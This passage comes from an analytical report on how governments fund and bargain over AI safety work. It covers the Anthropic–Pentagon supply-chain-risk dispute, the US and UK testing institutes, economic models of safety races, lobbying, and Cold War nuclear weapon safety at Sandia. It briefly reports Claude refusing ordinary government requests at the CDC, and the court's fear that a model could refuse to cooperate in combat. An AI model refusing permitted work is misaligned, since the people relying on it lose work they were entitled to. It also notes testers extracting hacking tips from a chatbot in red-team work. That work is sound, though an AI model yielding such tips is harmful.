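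The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. But its lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what contract it signed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have protected the company. If so, Hegseth's ultimatum was a poor bargaining tool, because a supplier has reason to give in to a threat only if doing so will keep it safe.

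The appeals court first signalled its view on 8 April, when it refused to suspend the designation before it. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war (the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas later wrote the majority opinion.

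Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and read unclear passages in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The 2018 law covers the risk that a person may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that a supplier can manipulate a system without meaning harm. The majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive, but considered motive irrelevant under this law.

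The majority relied on two examples. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. If the model refused to cooperate in combat, people could die. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it.

The majority accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, but found that they had not caused the designation. In its view, Hegseth lawfully excluded a supplier that had refused an essential contract term. It excused the lack of prior notice because the Iran war began within days of the dispute, and because Anthropic could respond afterwards.

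Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she read the 2018 law as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, so she would have struck this designation down too. Anthropic had argued that because "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, it should have a similar meaning. A practical reason to favour that reading is that without a requirement of intent, the law gives the defence secretary grounds to exclude any developer, since they all train their own models and can change the next version.

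### Could Anthropic have failed the military in combat?

The two courts reached opposite conclusions partly because they considered different ways a supplier could fail. Michael wrongly warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government abandoned the claim.

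Claude could also refuse a request by itself because of how Anthropic trained it. This happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the majority's example, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each version of Claude Gov before using it. Tests can't cover every situation in a war, so some risk remains, but the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.

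The majority's other example is disputed. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it. According to Steptoe's summary of the majority opinion, however, Anthropic asserted that a potential operation would break its terms. If both accounts concern the same incident, a question from one executive supports the Pentagon's fear much less than a formal objection would.

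The most realistic danger is that Anthropic might train its next model differently, or refuse to supply it. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it would have time to test the new one and keep the old one running, but it would then be using an ageing system while its enemies improved theirs. That risk is a good reason to contract with several suppliers, but it does not explain why the Pentagon also had to keep its contractors from using Claude.

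### The request for a rehearing

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force despite the California ruling. Contractors may have to identify and report any use of Anthropic's products in government work, and end it if the Pentagon tells them to. The reach of this ban was still unclear in October. Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal order needed to apply it broadly. The September ruling did not revive Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company.

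On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026).

Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but this one has better odds than most. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The conflict with the California ruling also helps Anthropic. Both courts could be right about hostile intent, since they interpreted different laws, but they disagree about why the government acted.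 No decision on the rehearing request had been reported by late November.

### What the dispute cost in safety spending

Because the dispute concerned usage restrictions, Anthropic's refusal was safety spending only in the wide sense. The profit it gave up on the contract is probably smaller than whatever business it lost because of the designation.

Lost sales could reduce research budgets indirectly. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and spends $400 million of it on safety research. If a designation costs it $2 billion in sales and it cuts all spending by the same 10 percent, safety research falls by $40 million but keeps its share of total spending. No such cut is visible at Anthropic, which moved staff to safety work and sold shares to the public after losing in the D.C. Circuit. Its shares were falling when Michael repeated the accusation on CNBC on 20 November, but the drop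 began the day before, so it does not measure the cost of the designation.

The threat of a penalty also affects suppliers that never receive one. A supplier will insist on a restriction if the restriction is worth more to it than

*c + qL*

where *c* is the profit it would lose on the contract, *q* is the chance that refusing leads to a designation, and *L* is what a designation would cost. Suppose the contract would bring in $50 million in profit and a designation would cost $2 billion. A supplier that thinks designation impossible will keep any restriction worth more than $50 million to it. If it thinks the chance is 10 percent, the restriction has to be worth more than $250 million. A court ruling that upholds a designation raises this figure further, because a supplier can no longer count on judges to reverse the penalty.

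### Whether the ruling deters safeguards

Seventeen former national security officials warned the D.C. Circuit on 20 October that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also argued that the Pentagon announced its decision first and found reasons later.

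The incentive is real, and the majority's reasoning strengthens it because a supplier can't protect itself by acting in good faith. But the word "any" is too broad. The Pentagon objected to limits on its own use of Claude, not to Anthropic's testing or security. Both Anthropic and OpenAI added safety measures in the autumn. A company with few military customers, direct or indirect, also has little to lose from a designation.

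The behaviour of other suppliers is weak evidence for the claim. If the eight companies that signed in May accepted "any lawful use" clauses, they may have done so because Hegseth's January order made the clauses a condition of getting a contract. They also signed before the September ruling, so their agreements are not evidence of its effect. OpenAI signed on the day Hegseth announced the designation and still obtained some limits, though only ones the Pentagon could describe as consistent with existing law. That suggests the threat discourages restrictions that go beyond the law more than safeguards in general.

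A supplier could also respond by avoiding military work altogether. It would keep its safeguards, and the Pentagon would have fewer models to choose from, which also worries the former officials.

A better test would compare companies with large defence sales to companies with almost none. If only the first group relaxes its usage restrictions after September 2026, the ruling is a likely cause. If both groups relax them, competition for customers is a better explanation. Researchers can make this comparison now with published usage policies, but they could learn more from the military contracts if the Pentagon released them.

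## Which government bodies pay for safety work, and how they compete

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos model, and a small Commerce Department office had an agreement with the company to test its systems. A developer that bargains with the government therefore deals with several patrons with different aims, and those that pay for safety work are among the smallest.

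### Two theories of how officials behave

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials, often a result that none of them would have chosen alone. Political scientists call this bureaucratic politics. An official's post influences what he or she wants. A defence official may think first about what soldiers would lose without a particular AI model, while a trade official may think first about exports. Who prevails depends on formal authority, skill and access to the president.

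The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, published the same year, that the heads of bureaus seek bigger budgets and can often get them because they know what their work costs and the legislature does not. Suppose each test of an AI model costs $1 million. The first test is worth $2 million to Congress, and each further test is worth $20,000 less than the one before. Congress would do best to buy about 50 tests. But a bureau that can make Congress choose between 100 tests and none can get $100 million, because 100 tests are worth about what they cost.

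### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people hack computers or make biological weapons. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget slightly higher, at $11.0 million.

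The administration has asked Congress for $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. Some of that would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, which is clearly safety spending. The request also mentions two goals that aren't safety work, speeding up innovation and getting other countries to adopt American AI.

Niskanen's theory fits this request badly. The same document sets the request for NIST as a whole at $854.0 million, 28 percent less than in 2026 even after excluding projects added by individual members of Congress. A bureau chief who wanted a bigger budget would not choose such a cut, but the White House budget office has the last word on what an agency may request. Niskanen also assumed that a bureau knows more about its work than anyone else does. In AI the developers know most, and IFP, a Washington think tank, complains that officials seldom get more than high-level, sanitised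 briefings about frontier systems.

The centre's recent history fits Allison's theory better. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of NIST took over as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its research. By October its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House.

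Those three will report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Kratsios's own office has a budget of $8.0 million a year, with no increase requested for 2027 (House Science Committee (2026)). He gained influence over a body with a larger budget because he works closer to the president, as Allison would expect.

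The administration's decision to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, is a better test because several officials competed to influence it. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people the president listens to, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but played only a minor part in the decision. It also played little part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

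Allison's theory doesn't explain everything. A senior Commerce official says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before the planned move, which he would hardly have done if officials always defended their own departments. Kratsios had also told Congress that the centre could use more resources (FedScoop (2026)). He may have believed this, or he may have expected to control the centre.

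In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An administration would then find it harder to abolish the centre, but could still ignore it. Some critics of the move to the White House fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others told AP that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The president's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy, includes Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. A developer that has fallen out with one government patron may therefore face the same official when it deals with another.

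### Britain's institute

AP puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) annual budget, which implies that AISI's budget is about $80 million. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, close to the 119 full-time safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic. Several of AISI's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who advises the prime minister on AI, previously led OpenAI's governance team. These careers give AISI expertise that few governments have, but also mean that its staff may later want jobs at the companies they test.

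The institute pays for outside research through the Alignment Project. By February 2026 the project had chosen its first 60 grants, and new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million. If the 60 grants shared all of it equally, each would be £450,000. That would pay for a doctoral student for several years, but for a researcher at a frontier lab for less than one year, at the earlier estimate of $800,000 a year.

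Government testers in Britain and the United States can test a model only if its developer consents, and they can't stop its release. This makes the British institute's reputation especially valuable, because it has little else to offer an American company. In the United States, other parts of the government can delay a model.

### Safety work inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon pays for a different kind of safety work, meant mainly to ensure that its own systems function in war. Its research agency, DARPA, runs several such programmes. AI Quantified looks for mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will work, SABER is building a team to attack military AI systems and find their weaknesses, and ASIMOV is developing tests of how well autonomous weapons could follow ethical rules. DARPA spends over $4 billion a year on research, but most of that has nothing to do with AI safety.

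The Pentagon's operational testing office has more formal power than CAISI or the British institute. Congress created it in 1983 to check whether weapons work under realistic conditions, and a major weapons programme can't begin full production until the office has reported to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support, which he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office covers every kind of weapon, so it's unclear how much of the cuts fell on AI testing. A chatbot bought as a prototype usually falls outside the rule on full production, unless the office decides to oversee it.

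The office may have resisted the cut, as Niskanen would have predicted, but it lost. It has few internal allies because its work can delay programmes that the armed services want. Other safety bodies probably have the same difficulty, since the accidents they prevent go unseen.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, roughly 1,200 times the American centre's budget for the same year. Most of the $13.4 billion was for drones and other vehicles, however, and it is a requested amount, while the centre's figure is actual funding. The Pentagon probably committed roughly $8 million at first to its four prototype agreements, which is less than the centre's budget for one year. Spending on buying AI later exceeds spending on testing it, when prototypes turn into orders.

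### What developers get for opening their models

On 5 May 2026 the American centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and had since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The new agreements cover tests before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may supply versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed. This lets testers see what a criminal could do after getting past a model's refusals.

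Developers spend staff time on government testing and accept a risk that secrets leak or a test embarrasses them. In return they get expertise that is hard to hire. A company can't easily find out whether its model reveals something classified about nuclear weapons, because its staff aren't allowed to know the answer. Outside testers also find ordinary faults. The British institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute shares such results with the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

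Developers also gain reputation and political goodwill. A company can tell customers that a government has examined its model, even if the examination found problems. Goodwill matters more when officials can delay a launch. After the delay to GPT-5.6, a developer would be unwise to treat a request from the centre as optional, whatever the agreement says.

Some critics suspect that companies offer voluntary testing to head off binding rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures from developers of the largest models. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes how opponents presented the bill as a threat to innovation before the governor vetoed it. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their federal testing agreements during the same weeks. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic said the amended version's benefits probably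 outweighed its costs, so a company's agreement to be tested is a poor guide to whether it wants regulation.

Testers without a legal right of access also have to consider how developers will react to what they publish. A developer may give them less access after they publish damaging results, but if they publish nothing, the public learns only that a test took place. A law requiring developers to submit their models would free testers from this choice, but it would not protect them from pressure inside the government.

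### Whether public money replaces private money

When a government pays for safety work, a developer may do less of its own, which economists call crowding out. Suppose a developer will gain 100 if its system causes no disaster, and the odds against a disaster rise with the square root of its safety spending. Suppose also that its best choice is to spend 4.5, which gives odds of 9 to 1 against a disaster, or a 10 percent chance of one. Public research then doubles the odds against a disaster at every level of spending. If the developer still spent 4.5, the chance of a disaster would fall to 5.3 percent. But its best choice is now to spend 3.0, which makes the chance 6.4 percent. The developer has cut its spending by a third, but the system is still safer than it was before the public research.

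The effect reverses if the system starts out more likely than not to cause a disaster. Safety spending then achieves so little that the developer spends less than it would if the money were more effective, and public research leads the developer to spend more.

Whether a grant adds to private safety work also depends on what it pays for. A grant for tests that a company would have run anyway mostly saves the company money. Tests that need classified knowledge add something new, since the company can't run them itself. Free compute falls between these cases. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which means that chips donated for safety research can free the company's own chips for other uses. A patron that wants to increase safety work therefore has to check the company's total safety work, not just the work done on the donated chips.

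The nearest evidence, from research in general, suggests that public money often attracts private money. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied defence research in rich countries and found that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent rise in privately funded research. But companies follow public research because they expect to sell something based on it, and much safety work has no buyer. The Alignment Project is a more relevant example because Anthropic and Amazon were among its first partners. Nobody has shown whether they increased their total spending on alignment or contributed money they would have spent on it elsewhere.

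### A cautious public developer

A government could also build a frontier system itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare "in some environments". UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a project designed to put safety before speed could reach advanced AI more safely and encourage private competitors to be more careful. The result depends on officials keeping the project cautious even when it falls behind, and on rivals slowing down in response.

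Rivals might not slow down, for example, if a public developer joined the simplified race between identical firms described earlier, with the same budget as each firm but only 5 percent of it spent on speed. In this version of the race, each firm would lose as much from a disaster as the prize is worth.

| Developers in the race | Speed share of each private firm | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
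| Two private firms | 20% | 20% |
| Three private firms | 25% | 25% |
| Two private firms and a cautious public developer | 21% | 19.3% |
| The same, if the public developer shares its gains | 19% | 17.4% |

In the third row, the private firms speed up slightly. They expect less from the race because the public developer might win it, so they have less to lose by hurrying. The total risk still falls a little because the public developer is cautious and sometimes wins. If the public developer put more than one ninth of its budget into speed, its entry would raise the total risk.

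The private firms slow down only in the last row, where each gets half the value of the prize if the public developer wins safely, as might happen if the government licensed the system to them at a low price. Gan likewise finds that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is divided and need not reinforce one lab's restraint. The comparison with the second row suggests that a government would reduce the risk much more by making an existing developer cautious than by adding a new one.

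Cost is the practical obstacle to a public developer, because the American testing centre's yearly budget is tiny compared with Anthropic's chip contracts alone. The Harris School says Switzerland is advancing a similar idea. Swiss universities released an open model called Apertus in 2025, but it was too far behind the leading commercial systems to show how rivals would react to a public developer that could win the race.

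### Cheaper compute as a safety policy

A government with less money could subsidise private developers instead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens to safety when the price of compute changes. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*:

*p = B · X_p^β* and *s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)*

*X_p* and *X_s* are the amounts of compute for each purpose, *A* and *B* are how productive the developer is, and *α* and *β* are how quickly extra compute produces results. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. A developer's chance of avoiding a disaster is *s/(1 + s)*, and its chance of winning equals its share of total performance.

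If the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer only when *θ* is greater than *α/β*. For example, suppose compute gets cheaper and a developer doubles both amounts. With *α* and *β* at 0.5 and *θ* at 1.5, *s* falls by about 16 percent, because the extra safety work doesn't fully offset the added danger. With *θ* at 0.5, *s* rises by about 19 percent. The arguments for taxing and for subsidising chips therefore both depend on *θ*, which nobody has measured for frontier systems.

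Governments can also offer discounts to particular developers. Each result then needs further assumptions.

| Policy | Result in the model | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A very large discount for one developer | The chance of disaster approaches zero | A disaster is costly to developers, and performance matters only for winning |
| A moderate discount for the more productive developer | Safer than giving it to the rival | More powerful systems are considerably harder to make safe |
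| A moderate discount for the developer that thinks safety is harder | Safer than giving it to the rival | Their beliefs differ greatly, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster |

A very large discount works because the rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about speed and spend its discounted compute on safety. A smaller discount can do harm because the rival cuts corners to keep up. In one set of examples, one developer was twice as productive as the other and the discount was 50 percent, and the safest policy when *θ* was high was to give no discount.

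Favouring the more cautious developer is even less reliable if caution means fearing a disaster more. Jensen and colleagues find many cases where subsidising the less cautious developer is safer. The subsidy relieves that developer of the pressure to hurry, while the more cautious one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

These results come from solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, so they are patterns rather than proofs. The model also assumes that no firms enter or leave the race. For a patron, its most important limitation is that the discount comes without conditions. A government that gave compute only to developers that met a safety standard might avoid some of the harm, and Jensen and colleagues suggest studying this in later work. The government would still have to check that developers met the standard through additional effort, which is difficult when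 all of a company's compute is interchangeable.

### Lobbying and election money

Developers can influence which government faction prevails by lobbying. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025, while Anthropic's spending rose from $720,000 to just over $3 million. These totals cover everything from chip exports to copyright, so they don't show how much of the lobbying concerned safety. They are also small compared with the companies' revenue. Some of the lobbying may increase government safety work, since OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American testing centre more money and support.

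Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025, including pledges. It supports candidates who want light federal rules in place of state laws. In November 2025 it chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, as its first target. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million, about twice what the American centre receives in a year, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

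Both sums are early figures for the 2026 elections, announced by the donors or committees themselves. The evidence for one alliance is firmer, because official filings show that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main committee supporting Donald Trump. The filings do not show what the couple received for it. Political committees like MAGA Inc. must name their donors, but Public First Action, a nonprofit, need not, so the record is less complete for its side.

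AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* lists other channels of influence, including officials who own shares in companies they regulate and former policymakers who take jobs with developers. Evidence that business leaders had contact with officials does not show that they changed a decision. Several business leaders reportedly took part in the argument over export controls on Mythos, for example. If their companies competed with Anthropic, they had a commercial reason to want the controls, and an official who wanted them for security reasons would have found these leaders convenient allies. To measure their influence, researchers would need to know what the officials had planned to do before the business leaders spoke to them.

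### Voters and what testing reveals

Politicians also have to consider voters, who may lose their jobs to AI or benefit from cheaper services. *When the Middle Class Undermines Progress* (Denisenko and Sonin, 2026) models when voters will support AI-friendly regulation, and finds that a larger middle class makes such reforms harder to pass. In the model, compensating people who lose out is most effective at winning political support when the welfare case for it is weakest.

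The third result is that regulatory sandboxes, trials in which companies can use AI under relaxed rules while officials observe, meet resistance because new information can break up the coalition that supports a reform. Suppose a rule that speeds up the use of AI would bring 40 voters $3,000 each and cost another 60 voters $1,000 each. If nobody knows who will gain and who will lose, everyone expects to gain $600 on average and may vote for the rule. Once a trial has shown who loses, those 60 will vote against it, although the total gain is the same.

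The model covers rules that promote AI rather than safety budgets, but safety tests can produce the same kind of unwelcome information. A politician who wants rapid adoption may prefer a testing body that advises officials privately to one that publishes. This may explain the American centre's silence, though secrecy about weapons or disorganisation could also explain it. Publishing the reports with dangerous details removed would weaken the political explanation.

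## Nuclear weapon safety as an earlier bargain between laboratories and the military

From 1973 to 1990, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico tried to persuade the US armed services to make older nuclear weapons safer. Sandia designs the electrical and mechanical parts of the weapons, while two other government laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, compete to design the nuclear explosives. A civilian agency, which became the Department of Energy in 1977, owned all three laboratories and paid for the warheads. The Pentagon set the requirements and paid for the missiles and aircraft that carried the warheads.

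### Four safety features and their costs

In a typical weapon, a shell of high explosive surrounds a plutonium core. The shell has to go off evenly on all sides to squeeze the core and cause a nuclear explosion. A crash or a bullet is more likely to set off the explosive at a single point. A weapon is one-point safe if such an accident produces almost no nuclear yield. In 1968 the Pentagon set the limit at a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT.

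The design itself had to meet this limit without a removable safety device. Livermore's first warhead for the Polaris submarine missile had relied on such a device, a neutron-absorbing wire that a motor pulled out of the core before firing. The wire could break or jam as it aged, which would have left the Navy with a dud. Adding one-point safety late therefore made warheads less reliable, while building it in limited designers' choices.

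Even without a nuclear explosion, a warhead's high explosive can scatter plutonium. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, estimates that one such accident could contaminate about 100 square kilometres and cost at least half a billion dollars to clean up. Insensitive high explosive makes this much less likely because it detonates on impact only at about 1,200 miles an hour, compared with about 100 for conventional high explosive. But it holds only two thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it has to be heavier or less powerful.

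Permissive action links are locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. They guard against theft and unauthorised use more than against accidents, and their main drawback is reduced readiness, since a crew without the code can't fire. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force denies. In 1990 Navy submarine crews could still physically launch their missiles without a code from outside, presumably because a code might not reach them in a war.

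The Sandia campaign focused mainly on the fourth feature, electrical isolation. A fire or a broken cable can send stray current to the parts that fire a weapon. By 1972, Sandia had developed a system that seals those parts behind barriers that power can cross only through two switches called strong links. One closes when an operator sends a special signal, and the other when the weapon senses its normal flight. A weak link, such as a capacitor that fails in heat, disables the weapon before a fire can destroy the strong links.

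Tests suggested that an accident would defeat a single strong link less than one time in a thousand. If the two strong links fail independently, an accident would defeat both less than one time in a million. The panel called the system relatively simple and inexpensive. Putting it into weapons already in service was harder, because the factories doing that work were also building new weapons.

### The campaign inside and outside Sandia

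*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) is an insider's account. Bill Stevens ran Sandia's nuclear safety department and took part in the campaign, so he is hardly neutral, but he cites many of the original letters and records the opposition within his own laboratory.

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the bombs carried by aircraft on alert were a serious risk in a fire or crash. In February 1974 his colleagues asked Sandia's top managers to support a retrofit. Two vice presidents successfully opposed it, arguing that it would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research.

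Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, went to the civilian agency in April and got no support there either. On 15 November 1974 Fowler put the warning in a letter, so officials could no longer say they had not been told. The letter proposed that over ten years the government retire or retrofit seven types of weapon and replace four more. Until then, Fowler wanted the Secretary of Defense to know the risks, and he wanted aircraft to carry these weapons on alert only when national security absolutely required it.

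The engineers also showed visitors weapon parts they had burned or crushed, including a charred circuit board that gave the talk its name, the Burned Board Briefing. Stevens estimates that about 5,000 people had seen the briefing by 1990. He describes the first official response as mostly delay, through detailed safety studies of each weapon. But he also praises the high technical quality of the joint study of 1975 and 1976, and Sandia used its results to make a stronger case for action in its next proposal.

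The Pentagon replied to that proposal in March 1979. It endorsed safer weapons in principle, accepted two retrofits, asked for more study of ten other weapons and recommended leaving out 17. The government carried out only three hardware retrofits. Sandia met many of its other aims as the services retired weapons early or changed where they deployed them.

### Why the services delayed

The Pentagon preferred to replace older weapons, and allowed retrofits only if they did not interfere with the production of new ones. This policy was reasonable for a bomb with two years left in service, since a retrofit might take longer than that, but much less so for a bomb with ten years left. The services could not be sure how long a bomb would stay in service, because replacements often ran late or never came. The B77, a new bomb meant to replace older ones, had Sandia's full safety system, but the government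 cancelled it in December 1977 because it cost too much.

One dispute about readiness involved the F-4 fighter. The aircraft was too old to send the signals that a new bomb, the B61-5, needed after take-off, so the Air Force had Sandia add a switch that could bypass one of the bomb's two safety components. Under the proposed rules, crews would set the switch to bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it there for the whole alert. If each component failed one time in a thousand, this would have raised the risk from one in a million to one in a thousand.

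Sandia objected in December 1977 that electrical faults in F-4s had already operated a safety component in one bomb. Its representative later argued that crews could wait until the last opportunity before take-off and still meet their deadline. The civilian agency had already approved interim rules, and it told Sandia to stop replying to headquarters directly. Sandia let the matter drop, partly because the F-4's role in the mission would soon end.

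Some officers also resented having a civilian laboratory judge weapons in military hands. Stevens blames an Army safety official for spending years obstructing an agreement to confirm the civilian agency's role. The two departments began negotiating it in the 1970s but didn't sign it until 1983.

The Pentagon did not pay for warheads. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) describes emails in which Peurifoy later complained that the Pentagon treated warheads as free goods, and said it should pay for their production. A buyer that pays nothing has little reason to ask for fewer weapons. But a retrofit would have been free to the Pentagon too, so saving money can't have been its main reason for refusing one. Factory capacity was scarce, and each old bomb sent back for a retrofit could delay a new one.

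### What the Drell panel found

Two earlier reviews had criticised the delay. In 1985 a presidential task group found it "distressing" that the government had known in 1973 how to improve the weapons but had not begun modifying them until 1984. Three years later reviewers led by Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, warned the Department of Energy that attention to safety had waned.

The Department of Energy's top nuclear weapons post, which carried responsibility for safety, had no permanent holder for more than three years before October 1990. In May 1990 department officials assured a Senate committee that the weapons were safe, but testimony from the directors of all three laboratories undercut that assurance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990).

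The worst case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. Its warhead lacked the new electrical system, and the panel feared that a fire during an engine-start drill could scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion. Engineers had warned about the missile since 1974. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off alert in June 1990, after press reports and pressure from Senator John Glenn, whom Peurifoy had briefed. The panel's report came out that December, too late to have prompted Cheney's order.

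Drell's colleagues on the panel were Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate in physics, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. The panel found that at the start of 1990, only 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had the modern electrical system and only 25 percent had insensitive explosive. New three-dimensional computer models also showed that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than experts had believed.

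The panel explained the cost of safety most clearly for the Trident II submarine missile. In 1983 the Navy had chosen conventional explosive for its W88 warheads, which sit around a rocket motor whose fuel can detonate. To use insensitive explosive instead, the Navy would have had to accept one of three losses:

| Choice | Military cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the range and all eight warheads | A modest cut in each warhead's yield |
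| Keep the yield and all eight warheads | Perhaps 10 percent less range |
| Keep the range and yield | Seven warheads on each missile instead of eight |

The third choice would have reduced the full load of a submarine with 24 missiles from 192 warheads to 168. Safer fuel in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent. The Navy considered the safety benefit minor because it handled these missiles at isolated sites. The panel thought the end of the Cold War had changed the balance between safety and performance. It asked for a policy review but did not explicitly recommend that the Navy redesign the missile.

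It did recommend the new electrical system for every weapon, and insensitive explosive and fire-resistant cores for every weapon carried on aircraft. It also proposed reversing the burden of proof in disputes, so that officials would have to show a weapon was safe before deploying it. Independent "red teams" would look for faults and could take unresolved disagreements to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. Until then, the main safety groups had military chairmen, and most of their members reported to the service that was buying the weapon.

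The Drell panel's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the Soviet collapse. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all bombers off alert and withdrew nuclear artillery, which removed many of the dangers without modifying any warheads. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 assessment by an advocacy group called the Los Alamos Study Group, concluded that retirements and changes in handling had mostly resolved the panel's concerns. It also reported that Drell by then no longer thought the nuclear parts were worth redesigning. The W88 warhead still uses conventional explosive, which the government renewed in a refurbishment that began production in 2021.

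Experts still disagree about adding safety features to existing warheads. At a workshop that the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) summarised, some participants thought engineers could do this confidently, while others feared that altering the nuclear parts would make the warheads less reliable. They broadly agreed that officials should first compare costs and benefits, and also consider measures outside the nuclear parts.

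### Los Alamos against Livermore

The government founded Livermore in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. The two laboratories proposed designs for each new warhead, and officials chose one. As in other military procurement, the competitors had an incentive to offer what the customer valued, which during the Cold War was mainly a large explosion from a light warhead. A laboratory that volunteered to use heavier explosive therefore risked losing the job.

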